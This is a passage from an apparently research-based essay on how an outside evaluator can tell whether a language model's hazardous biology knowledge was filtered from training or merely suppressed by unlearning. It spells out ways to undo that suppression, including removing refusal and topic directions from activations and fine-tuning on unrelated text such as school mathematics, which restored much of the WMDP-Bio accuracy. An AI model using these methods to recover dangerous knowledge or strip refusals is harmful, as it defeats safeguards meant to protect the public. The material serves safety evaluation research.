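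The competition used macro-F1, the average of a 0-to-1 score for each of the three categories. Berta and Cerquitelli scored 0.32 to 0.33 when they combined several questions about one person, and 0.28 to 0.29 on single questions. They beat the official baseline, but a program that labeled every fact "retained" could score up to 0.33 by doing well on that category and getting zero on the other two. They conclude that these statistics carry a useful signal, but with scores this low, the signal seems too weak to tell a forgotten fact from one the model never saw.

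### Refusals, gibberish and sharp edges

Without a reliable classifier, an evaluator may look for more obvious signs of suppression, such as nonsensical replies and stock refusals. In *From Evasion to Concealment*, Gu, Huang and colleagues point out that such answers can give the impression that someone suppressed information deliberately. They designed an unlearning method to avoid giving this impression, so the absence of these signs is not good evidence that nothing was suppressed.

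A stock refusal doesn't show whether a model has hazardous knowledge, because developers can train both ignorant and knowledgeable models to refuse. A plain "I don't know" is also ambiguous. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) added a fifth option to the WMDP biology questions, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and a version of Zephyr-7B unlearned with NPO chose it more than 90% of the time. A model that was never taught the material and reports its ignorance honestly should do the same. To distinguish the two, an evaluator could offer the same option on equally obscure questions from other fields. If the model admits ignorance about virology but guesses about geology, someone has probably trained it to treat virology differently.

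Gibberish on only one subject is harder to explain unless someone altered the model. When Reisizadeh and colleagues removed the answer options and let the NPO model write freely, it produced gibberish. Someone who has read little virology usually writes something wrong but readable, and a language model trained on plenty of other text should too. But a filter that removes single words could make a model write broken sentences on the subject, and a small model can become incoherent on any technical topic. The evaluator can check this by asking about equally technical subjects that no one would want to suppress. Gibberish on only the hazardous subject would be good evidence that someone altered the model, but not that the model still has the knowledge, since a developer can also apply unlearning to a filtered model.

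A sharp drop in performance between closely related subjects can also be a sign of suppression. For example, a model might answer detailed questions about plant viruses but fail simple ones about a related family that infects animals. But a filter that discards every training document with two terms from a list can cause a similar drop where the list's coverage ends. Unlearning also doesn't always produce a sharp drop between subjects. RMU, for example, lowered Zephyr's score on general virology too. Even an ordinary model may answer questions about one virus well and a close relative poorly, because public interest in the two differs.

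Easy questions may distinguish unlearning from filtering better than hard ones. Filters miss passing mentions, so a filtered model should still learn some facts that appear in newspapers and school textbooks. If a model can give specialist details of one subject but none of the common facts about a closely related one, that fits unlearning better than filtering. This test is plausible but not established, and a very strict filter could produce the same pattern.

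### Correct answers that appear only sometimes

Most tests of unlearning check only the model's most likely answer. Chat services usually sample instead, choosing each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues studied evaluations that sample many answers to each question and count the question as leaked if any answer is right.

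They generated 200 answers to each question. If *c* of those are correct, the chance that a random selection of *k* contains at least one correct answer is

1 − C(200 − *c*, *k*) / C(200, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Averaging this over all questions gives the leakage at *k* samples. Rare answers soon count for a lot. If only 2 of the 200 answers are correct, a selection of 128 will include at least one of them 87% of the time.

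One of their tests used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. The original model was trained on all the authors, and the unlearned models were altered copies of it. TOFU also provides a reference model that was never trained on the authors the unlearned models were meant to forget. A separate program checked whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Model | Leakage, 1 sample | Leakage, 128 samples |
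|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Never-taught reference | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO (a variant of NPO) | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE-GradDiff (their own method) | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues treat the rising figures as evidence that unlearned models still hold the information. But the figure also rises for the reference model, which was never taught the facts. By 128 samples, it has given at least one answer judged correct for 62% of the questions. These answers must be lucky guesses, inferences from the question or mistakes by the judging program. NPO's figure is 12 points higher, which may well reflect remaining knowledge, but BLUR-NPO's is lower than the reference model's.

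A model can sometimes guess the answer to a question about an article it never trained on. For example, one question in the news test was which new bus route replaced route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The model that had never trained on the article gave the correct answer, 669, in its best of 64 samples. A model that tries numbers close to 666 doesn't need many attempts to reach 669.

Multiple-choice questions are even less suitable for this method. A model that guesses at random among four options will pick the right one at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − 0.75ᵏ, which is 68% for 4 attempts and 99% for 16. So a rise in leakage on WMDP multiple choice with more samples, as happened with RMU, doesn't by itself show that the model knows anything.

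Counting how often the right answer appears would be more useful. In the bus example, an evaluator could compare how often the model answers 669 with how often it answers 667, 668 and 670. Guessing alone should not make 669 more common than the others, but suppressed knowledge might. Reisizadeh and colleagues also observed that once a model happens to produce the first word or digit of a suppressed answer, it can assign very high probability to the rest. An evaluator could supply that first piece and check whether the model completes an arbitrary detail correctly, though the first piece of a short answer may reveal most of it.

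The service's sampling settings also affect how much leakage an evaluator sees. Many services sample only from the most likely tokens, using the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen share. When this share was 20%, leakage on TOFU hardly rose as the researchers took more samples. An evaluator who cannot change the share might see no leakage from a model that would leak under a different setting.

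The RULE-GradDiff result suggests an opposite sign of suppression, in which a model is right less often than ignorance would explain. In 128 samples, that model gave a correct answer to only 4% of the questions, compared with 62% for the model that had never seen the facts. Lack of variety could also explain this without suppression, because a model that repeats nearly the same answer each time has few chances to be right by luck.

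### Scores below chance

Multiple choice makes this easier to measure, because the evaluator can calculate what an ignorant model should score. On 400 questions with four options each, a model that guesses will get 100 right on average. The standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is

√(400 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 8.7.

Suppose the model gets only 70 right on a test of 400 four-option questions. This is about 3.5 standard deviations below the average of 100 for guessing, and a guessing model would score that low only about once in 5,000 tests. One explanation is that the model recognizes some of the right answers and avoids them. If it recognized 120, avoided all of them and guessed on the other 280 questions, it would get 280 × 0.25 = 70 right on average.

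A score of 70 rules out guessing, but a model that knows none of the answers can still get it by always choosing the same letter. If A is correct on only 70 of the 400 questions, a model that always answers A will score 70. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) describes the scores of unlearned models as unstable when the answer options change order, so this is a realistic concern. The evaluator can deal with it by asking each question four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. A model that always answers A will then get exactly 25%.

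Changing the order of the options doesn't help if the model prefers short ones. On the WMDP biology questions, the longest option is correct 46% of the time, which leaves 54% for the other three. A model that chose at random among those three would score 18%, or 72 out of 400, without recognizing any correct answers. Guessing among all four would score 25% on average. The evaluator should therefore check the length of the options the model chooses, or use questions whose options are about equally long. Common misconceptions can also lower the score when a question includes a wrong answer that many people believe.

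A score that stays well below chance after these checks is strong evidence that the model has some of the knowledge, because a model can't consistently avoid right answers without some way of recognizing them. This test doesn't require a comparison model, which makes it unusually valuable to an outside evaluator.

A score at chance shows no sign of suppression. Reisizadeh and colleagues made the NPO model from one that knew much of the material, but it scored 26% on WMDP biology no matter how many samples they took.

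### Finding which items a developer unlearned

An evaluator who suspects unlearning may also want to know what the developer targeted. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) reports that an evaluator with access to the weights can identify the unlearned data with up to 99% accuracy. *FUMA*, a version of the study written for a Stanford course, compares this with what the outputs reveal.

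Each test model was a copy of LLaMA-2 7B that had unlearned a single question and answer, about either a fictional author or a real public figure. The evaluator received five questions and had to pick the unlearned one, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

Access to the model's outputs hardly helped. When GPT-4 read the model's answers and chose the most suspicious, it was right 22.5% of the time. Ranking the questions by the probability the model assigned them, lowest first, gave 19.8%, and a more elaborate version of this ranking gave 22.7%. With about 100 test models, none of these results differs reliably from guessing.

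With the model's weights, the researchers could calculate each question's gradient, which measures how strongly training on that question would change the model. Unlearning raises the model's error on one question while leaving its error on similar questions mostly unchanged. This makes the error rise steeply around the unlearned question, which gives that question a large gradient. Choosing the question with the largest gradient identified the unlearned one 40.5% of the time.

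The 99% figure depends on how the researchers did the unlearning. They put the changes into small added matrices, as in circuit breaking, and compared the gradient in those matrices with the gradient everywhere else. The comparison worked even with 1,000 candidate questions, where the method based on outputs almost never succeeded. But a developer can merge the added matrices into the original weights before release, and an evaluator could then no longer separate them. The researchers were right 32.7% of the time when they used only the gradient outside the added matrices. They expect the method to work when unlearning changes all the weights, but did not test this.

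Outputs may reveal more when a developer has unlearned a whole subject instead of one fact. Papernotes reports that Chen, Pal and colleagues could tell with over 70% accuracy whether a question belonged to the unlearned material, using statistics such as how spread out the model's word probabilities are. An earlier version of the model also helps. Mou and colleagues compared the model's error on each question before and after unlearning and were right 49.3% of the time. *TRACE* (2026) reports that changes in the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, expose which tokens were involved in unlearning. Detecting these changes also requires the weights from before and after.

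These methods identify what a developer unlearned only if some unlearning took place. A model can also have a large gradient on a question because it never learned the answer. If an evaluator gave the five-question test to a filtered model, one of the questions would still rank highest.

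## Bringing back unlearned knowledge by training on something else

An evaluator who can fine-tune a model has a more direct test than searching its answers for signs of suppression. In the Deep Ignorance recovery curves, the training text contained the answers, so a rising score could mean that a model was recovering old knowledge or learning the material for the first time. Deeb and Roger (2024) distinguish the two in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by fine-tuning a model on some of the facts it was supposed to lose, then testing it on other such facts that it could not infer from the training set.

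For example, a model might be trained on facts such as Juan Carlos I becoming king of Spain in 1975, then tested on when the arcade game Pac-Man came out. Knowing the first date doesn't help with the second. If the model fails the Pac-Man question before this training and answers it correctly afterwards, Pac-Man's release date was probably in its weights all along.

### Why the untouched facts matter

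The evaluator randomly divides facts that the original model knows into a training group and a test group. After the model has undergone unlearning on both groups, the evaluator fine-tunes it on the training group and measures its accuracy on the test group. This can work because an unlearning method usually suppresses all its target facts in much the same way, so training the model to state some of them again weakens the suppression of the rest.

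Deeb and Roger also define what it would mean for a fact to be gone. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but suppose that history had gone differently and the original model had learned 1949. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the weights afterwards should look the same in both cases, apart from the random variation of training. In symbols,

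I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the original weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the weights reveal nothing about the answer, the model can only guess. High accuracy on the test group therefore means that the information survived.

The definition applies only to facts that a model can't infer from general knowledge. For example, a model can use general knowledge about the World Health Organization to rule out most dates without having stored the right one. The definition also doesn't apply to skills such as programming, because practice on some programming problems helps with others.

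### Four sets of facts and a recovery of at least 88%

Deeb and Roger ran the test on four sets of multiple-choice questions:

- Years contains major events of the 20th century, and the model has to give the year of each.
- MMLU is the academic benchmark, which they grouped into ten broad categories with little in common. They trained on four categories, tested on one and used the other five to check that the model kept its other knowledge.
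- WMDP-Deduped contains 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They removed questions that test a skill and questions that resemble one another.
- Random Birthdays contains invented people with random birth years. No model could know these, so the researchers first taught them to the model.

Each run retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on another 157. Most experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods, which were RMU, gradient difference, and training on false statements made from the wrong options. Gradient difference runs training in reverse on the target facts while training normally on other text. The researchers used plain sentences to unlearn the facts, but retrained and tested the model on multiple-choice questions.

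RMU and gradient difference both lowered accuracy substantially, and the false statements lowered it less. After retraining, accuracy on the untouched facts returned close to its original level with every method. Deeb and Roger summarize this as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The rate was above 88% in every case where the model had lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other material through unlearning. Retraining the original model too makes the comparison fairer, because practice with the question format might help any model.

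The recovery rate counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scores 70% after retraining and the unlearned model scores 62%, the recovery rate is 62/70, or 89%. But a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36%. If we count only points above 25%, the unlearned model's recovery rate is 37/45, or 82%. The true recovery is therefore somewhat lower than the reported rate, but still large.

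To check that the retraining did not teach the test facts, Deeb and Roger ran it on a copy of the model that had never learned the random birthdays. Its highest accuracy was 31.2%, far below that of the models that had learned the birthdays. This is a little above chance, as expected from the best of several attempts on a small test.

This control is less reassuring for WMDP because WMDP's correct options tend to be long, whereas random birth years contain no clue to the correct option. Training on several hundred WMDP questions could teach a model to prefer long options, which would raise its score on the untouched questions even if it had no stored knowledge of the answers. The results on Years and Random Birthdays don't have this weakness.

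Deeb and Roger also tried to make their own test fail, since retraining might work only when a model suppresses a whole category, such as all birthdays, and not when it suppresses facts about particular people. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers, so the knowledge was certainly still there, and applied unlearning to the second half for only some of the people. Accuracy fell to 32% on the unlearned birthdays and to 72% on the ones the model was meant to keep. Retraining brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 92%.

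*Erase or Hide?* (2025) later used the same design on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. Unlearning had lowered accuracy on the target facts to 0%. In the case with the largest recovery, training on a tenth of those facts raised accuracy on the others above 60%. Training on 1,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca collection, all unrelated to the target facts, also brought back knowledge in most of the unlearned models.

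### Removing a direction from a model's activations

An evaluator with the weights can also try to undo suppression without any training. A token's activations at a given layer are several thousand numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Some of the directions the arrow can point correspond to recognizable behavior. For example, researchers can average a chat model's activations on harmful requests, subtract the average on harmless ones, and often get a direction that controls whether the model refuses.

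To remove a direction, the evaluator changes each activation *h* to

h′ = h − (h · u)u,

where *u* is an arrow of length 1 in that direction. The product h · u measures how far *h* extends along *u*, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. In two dimensions, if h = (3, 4) and u = (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). Doing this at every layer prevents later layers from putting the direction back.

RMU is an obvious target for this method because it trains a model to produce large activations in one random direction whenever a text is hazardous. In 2024 an informal research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, estimated that direction for Zephyr-7B by comparing the original model's average activations on hazardous prompts with those of the RMU version. Removing the estimated direction from the RMU model's activations turned most of its gibberish back into coherent text. It also restored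 about 71% of the accuracy lost on WMDP biology questions and 45% of that lost on cybersecurity questions.

The rest did not come back. When asked about drug resistance in influenza, the original model gave a specific answer, but the repaired model wrote in good English that no such case was known. RMU may have destroyed some of the knowledge, or suppressed it in a way that this method doesn't reverse.

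### Three tests on six unlearned versions of one model

A 2026 study applied both direction removal and further training to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The original model scores 73.2% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark, and the unlearned versions score between 26% and 35%. Four of the six each used a different method: RMU, NPO, gradient difference (GradDiff), and IDK-AP, which trains a model to reply that it doesn't know.

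The remaining two, ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU, add a safeguard from *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), designed to make unlearning survive later training. During unlearning, the safeguard adds a penalty that grows with how strongly training on some unrelated text would change the model. If that effect is small, later fine-tuning on the same text should disturb the unlearning less.

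The study first tested whether the models knew the missing answers but refused to give them. It looked for a refusal direction in each version and checked on separate harmful requests whether removing the direction stopped the refusals. This worked cleanly only for ILU-RMU, whose refusal rate fell from 98% to 0%. Its WMDP-Bio score did not rise, and the statistics rule out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. Removing a comparison direction or random directions did not change the score either.

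For ILU-RMU, then, refusal and unlearning seem to be separate mechanisms. This is less surprising given that a model can't refuse a multiple-choice test scored this way. The other five versions gave no usable result. Removing the direction only partly reduced RMU's refusals, and IDK-AP already complied with most harmful requests. The GradDiff, NPO and NPO-ILU versions wrote too incoherently for their refusals to mean much.

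The study then removed a target-subject direction, calculated as in the Zephyr experiment, and separately fine-tuned each version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores after each intervention, and MMLU scores before and after fine-tuning. The starting scores for the direction test were within 0.3 points of those in the table.

| Version | WMDP-Bio at start | Direction removed | After mathematics | MMLU, before and after mathematics |
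|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 65.3%, 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3%, 41.1% |
| GradDiff | 26.4% | no confirmed rise | 54.1% | 24.9%, 54.7% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | no confirmed rise | 44.3% | 54.7%, 57.1% |

Removing the target-subject direction recovered 57% of the lost accuracy for RMU, 61% for ILU-RMU, 64% for NPO and 19% for IDK-AP. MMLU scores stayed flat, and removing comparison directions had no significant effect. The direction itself can't have supplied the answers, because the same direction was used for every question and a single direction can't encode over a thousand answers.

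But calculating the direction requires the original model, which an outside evaluator usually doesn't have. The test is practical mainly when someone has applied unlearning to a model that was already public. A filtered model has no earlier version to compare it with.

Fine-tuning on mathematics doesn't require access to the original model. According to the study's text, WMDP-Bio scores rose for five of the six versions, but its table shows a rise for all six. The RMU version gained 41.4 points and came within four points of the original model. School mathematics problems contain no virology, so the training could not have taught the model these answers. The RMU version's MMLU score fell slightly, so a general improvement doesn't explain the gain.

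The GradDiff result is harder to interpret because the model's MMLU score rose by 29.8 points, slightly more than its WMDP-Bio score. Unlearning had apparently damaged the model's general abilities, and training on mathematics repaired them. Some suppressed virology knowledge may have come back too, but the scores don't show this.

### What counts as a recovered answer

A model's multiple-choice score can also rise because the model has recovered its ability to guess from the answer options. Models tested in Deep Ignorance scored up to 55% from the options alone. An unlearned model that can't process the options properly loses this ability, and any repair may restore it. NPO-ILU's 44.3% and IDK-AP's 40.4% after training on mathematics could therefore reflect very little knowledge of virology. RMU's 69.5% is too high to be explained this way. An evaluator could settle the doubtful cases with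 cloze questions or the "robust" questions from Deep Ignorance.

The 2026 study checked its results by having the models explain their answers. It sampled questions that the RMU and ILU-RMU versions answered correctly only after the target-subject direction was removed. The explanations supported the correct option in 40% of these answers for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the others, the explanation contradicted the chosen option, didn't support it or made no sense.

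The other answers were not necessarily lucky guesses, because even on questions that the same two versions had answered correctly all along, the reasoning supported the answer only 60% to 63% of the time. Unlearning had damaged the models' ability to explain their answers, even where they kept the knowledge. The samples were small, and a smaller check after the mathematics training gave similar results. The NPO and NPO-ILU models wrote incoherent text, so their higher scores show that they chose different options but are little evidence that they could use the knowledge.

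### Why unrelated training undoes unlearning

One possible reason is that unlearning moves a model's weights only a short way, and further training moves them back. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tested this in small networks whose weights researchers can interpret directly. It erased one concept from a network, trained the network on unrelated ones, and measured how much of the resulting change in the weights lay along the line of the erasure. The share was consistently close to 100%, so training on the remaining concepts had largely reversed the erasure. It is uncertain whether the same happens in a model with billions of weights.

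Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a language model on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the unlearned information. In their own experiments on Zephyr-7B, the effects of both RMU and NPO wore off during training on school mathematics and on news articles. RMU started with a lower WMDP-Bio score than NPO, but its effect wore off faster, as it did in the six-version study.

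The 2026 study did not include a never-taught model. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models' scores stayed flat during training on WikiText, which suggests that a never-taught model would gain nothing from training on mathematics. But an evaluator can't assume this for every kind of model. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent facts such as "Paris is in France" as relations between lists of numbers. It found that a model retrained without the target facts also got better at them after further training on other data, possibly because facts in such a graph can imply one another. The evaluator therefore has to measure how much more the suspect model gains than the never-taught one.

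### Sentence structure and the choice of training text

Some fine-tuning texts bring back far more unlearned knowledge than others. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) showed that training on related text could bring back names that the text never mentioned. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) compared texts more and less closely related to the unlearned subject and found that closely related texts generally brought back more, although even barely relevant text brought back some knowledge.

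Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the sentence structure of the retraining text matters more than its subject. They point out that BLUR's texts differed in length, so one pass through a longer text gave the model more training. When they gave every text the same number of training steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text ("Lorem ipsum") worked about as well as passages about Harry.

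To separate structure from subject, they used the fictional authors of TOFU. They made a model unlearn ten authors and then tested whether it could give their full names. A typical question began "What is the full name of the author" and went on to give a place and date of birth. One training set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. Another asked for full names in the same wording, but of different authors. They measured how alike two sentences are as

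similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence),

where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the set with the same wording and 0.23 for the set about the same authors.

In one comparison, 23 steps of training on the set with the same wording brought back 80% of the names, while the same number of steps on the set about the same authors brought back none. Yoon and colleagues also used each set to train a reference model that had never been taught the names, and it gave none of them at any point. The recovered names therefore came from the unlearned model's weights.

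The researchers' explanation is that unlearning made the stock phrasing in answers unlikely but left the names themselves fairly intact. An answer such as "The full name of the author is ..." consists mostly of this phrasing. When the researchers supplied the opening of the sentence, the unlearned model completed about 90% of the names correctly. Training on similar sentences makes the model produce the opening again, which lets it complete the name.

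A test on the real Harry Potter books gave a similar result. Training on passages about Harry had little effect, although they contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. Training on trivia in the same wording about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday, brought much of the knowledge back.

The evidence for hazardous subjects is thinner. Yoon and colleagues had Zephyr-7B unlearn the WMDP text collections and tested it with five questions on a passage about two human enzymes. They then replaced the passage's key terms with nonsense words and trained the model on it. About 24 steps of training restored almost all the knowledge, while training on nonsense in the style of the test questions restored much less. But the altered passage still named one of the enzymes and kept some of the surrounding biology, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate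 the effect of the text's structure from the effect of its subject.

Similar structure isn't always necessary, either. Training on school mathematics problems restored most of the knowledge RMU had suppressed, even though the problems look nothing like biology papers. The wording of the training text may matter more for the methods that Yoon and colleagues tested on TOFU. Those methods penalize the model's answers or push them away from the original model's answers, whereas RMU disrupts activations.

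An evaluator usually doesn't know which method a developer used or on what text, so one fine-tuning text is not enough. A reasonable selection would include ordinary prose, exam questions and scientific papers, all on subjects far from the suspected one. A model that never learned the suspected subject should get the same training for comparison, since the false biology documents in Deep Ignorance raised the scores of filtered models that had little to recover. The way of training also matters, because Yoon and colleagues found that training small added matrices brought knowledge back faster than training all the weights.

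### When nothing comes back

A model whose score stays flat after all this may never have learned the material. It may also have learned the material and permanently lost it, or still have it in a form that the training didn't recover.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, describe a model that had learned the material but recovered little of it after unlearning. They applied 50 rounds of unlearning to Yi-6B, changing only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the target material fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on material the model was meant to keep also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. Whether the knowledge was gone or deeply suppressed, an evaluator would have been wrong to conclude from the small recovery that the model had never learned it.

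Deeb and Roger expected their test to fail if a model suppressed each fact in a different part of its network. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, built something close to such a model. They divided the WMDP questions into three groups, then trained the model to unlearn group A while keeping B and C, then to unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally to unlearn all three. They wanted the model to suppress A by a separate mechanism that training on B or C would leave in place.

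After ordinary RMU, training on the questions in group C raised accuracy on group A to 43%. After the staged version, accuracy reached only 26% with the same training, about what guessing would give. That low score depended partly on the format of the training text. When Qian and colleagues trained the staged model on plain text about group C instead of quiz questions, accuracy on group A rose to 36%. An evaluator who used only the quiz questions could easily have concluded that the model knew nothing about group A.

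Whether the knowledge comes back can also depend on the training settings. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had altered to resist harmful fine-tuning. They recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model, but only after trying more learning rates and training lengths than they had needed for the other methods. A single run that recovers nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

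If the training doesn't raise the suspect model's score, the evaluator can learn more by running the same training on a model that is known to be unlearned. If that model's score rises, ordinary RMU or circuit breaking becomes an unlikely explanation for the suspect model's low score. The low score could still result from filtering, or from unlearning that was unusually thorough or designed to withstand this kind of training.

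## How quickly knowledge comes back: experiments with medical text

If training on unrelated text recovers no knowledge, an evaluator can train the model on the suspected subject. Every model improves with such training, as in *Deep Ignorance*, so the evidence has to come from how each model improves. Researchers have studied this most closely with medical text, using models small enough to train many times with different training histories.

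### Building and reading a recovery curve

To build a recovery curve, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on one set of texts about the subject and tests it every few steps on another set. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models with questions. The medical experiments mostly measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts a text:

loss = −(1/*n*) · Σᵢ log p(*xᵢ* | *x₁* … *xᵢ₋₁*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss means the model predicts the text better. If the loss rises by 0.7, the model typically gives the right token about half the probability it did before.

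The starting level measures how badly the model predicts the subject before any fine-tuning, and the early slope measures how much the first few steps change the loss. Researchers then count how many training tokens the model needs to match an unfiltered model's loss. An outside evaluator can measure the starting level and slope directly, but needs an unfiltered model of the same size and training to count the tokens.

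The experiments use medicine in place of hazardous subjects because small models learn too little about hazardous subjects to test a filter. If a model with a few hundred million parameters can't answer questions about dangerous pathogens even when it trains on unfiltered data, its wrong answers after filtering don't show that the filter worked. Models of this size do learn some medicine from ordinary web pages, and researchers can measure it with public exams. Medicine is also closely related to biology, so researchers can test whether a filter meant to remove medicine removes biology too. The substitution is imperfect because medical text is common on the web while text on hazardous virology is rare, and a model may relearn common knowledge differently from rare facts.

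### Filtering by document and by word

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Only about 23% of these pages contain no medical tokens, so a document filter leaves many medical words in the pages it keeps. It also discards harmless text, since only half of the tokens in the pages their document classifier flagged were medical.

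Filtering single tokens avoids both problems, but it requires labeling each token first. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated any medical feature, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" would count, not just "catheter". They trained a much smaller classifier on these labels and ran it over the full training set. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

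To measure the effect, they asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text, and divided the filtered model's computing by that amount. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the result was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for replacing medical tokens with a placeholder. In these experiments the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, so computing grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A factor of 30 therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters:

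1.8 billion / √30 ≈ 330 million

The same calculation for a factor of 7,000 gives about 22 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. The trend is clearer than the exact number. Both kinds of filtering had more effect in larger models, and filtering tokens had more effect than filtering documents at every size.

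The filtered models also scored around chance on two medical exams. To test the models without answer options, Rathi and Radford asked chat versions of the largest ones common health questions and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 grade the replies. The token-filtered models' replies were about a quarter as coherent and relevant as the unfiltered model's, and at most a tenth as correct. Document filtering lowered the grades less.

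Some of the wrong answers look like genuine ignorance. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, a token-filtered model discussed temperatures below freezing. When asked how adults get botulism, it listed bullying and social media as causes. The document-filtered model connected botulism with food but gave the causes of other kinds of food poisoning. Other replies got stuck in loops, such as one about bone cysts that kept repeating the word "bacteria."

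Filtered models can also learn to refuse, but how well depends on the filter. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the chat models to decline health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model that had read medical tokens without learning to predict them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

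Rathi and Radford suspect that the placeholder model only had to distinguish words it had seen in training from words it had not, which is fairly easy. If so, a model may refuse one subject and nothing else simply because the subject is unfamiliar.

### Comparing filtering with unlearning

The 7,000-fold figure describes how little medicine a model learned in pretraining, but the difference in how hard the model is to teach afterwards is much smaller. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models, and models that had undergone RMU, on papers from PubMed, an archive of biomedical research. For each model, they chose the learning rate (which sets how far each step changes the weights) that brought it to the unfiltered model's loss soonest.

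At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed the least text. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much, the model that read medical tokens without learning to predict them needed 3 times as much, and the placeholder model needed 13 times as much. A different learning rate or training text could easily produce or hide a factor of 1.5.

The curves differ more in shape. The RMU model started with a loss of 10.73 on medical text, about three times that of the placeholder model. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 100,000 vocabulary tokens would have a loss of 11.5, so the RMU model predicted medical papers almost as badly as if it knew no English. Ignorance of medicine can't explain such a high loss, because a model that has never read a medical paper still knows grammar and common words. The RMU model's loss then fell steeply within a couple of steps, while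 the filtered models' loss fell gradually.

A loss near 11 on one subject and a normal loss elsewhere is strong evidence that someone altered the model. An evaluator can measure these losses without fine-tuning, provided the service gives access to the probabilities the model assigns to a supplied text. A normal loss before fine-tuning is weaker evidence that the model is unaltered, because an unlearning method can suppress a model's answers to questions without raising its loss on papers that much.

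The steep fall is harder to interpret, since it shows that the alteration wore off but not that medical knowledge came back. *DETER* provides a useful test of whether it did, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model they had already filtered.

### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi pretrained models with between 113 million and about 1 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. In a test sample, this filter removed 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical.

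Each DETER model was trained on the filtered corpus, with the most medical of the discarded documents serving as examples of what not to predict. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on these documents. The ordinary steps in between kept its other abilities from collapsing.

They then fine-tuned every model on PubMed until it matched the unfiltered model's loss. The table gives the results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The second column shows how far each model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions exceeded the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens.

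| Model | Extra loss on medical answers | PubMed tokens to match | Steps, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million | 2 to 3 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million | 4 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million | 5 to 6 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 2.09 million | 51 |

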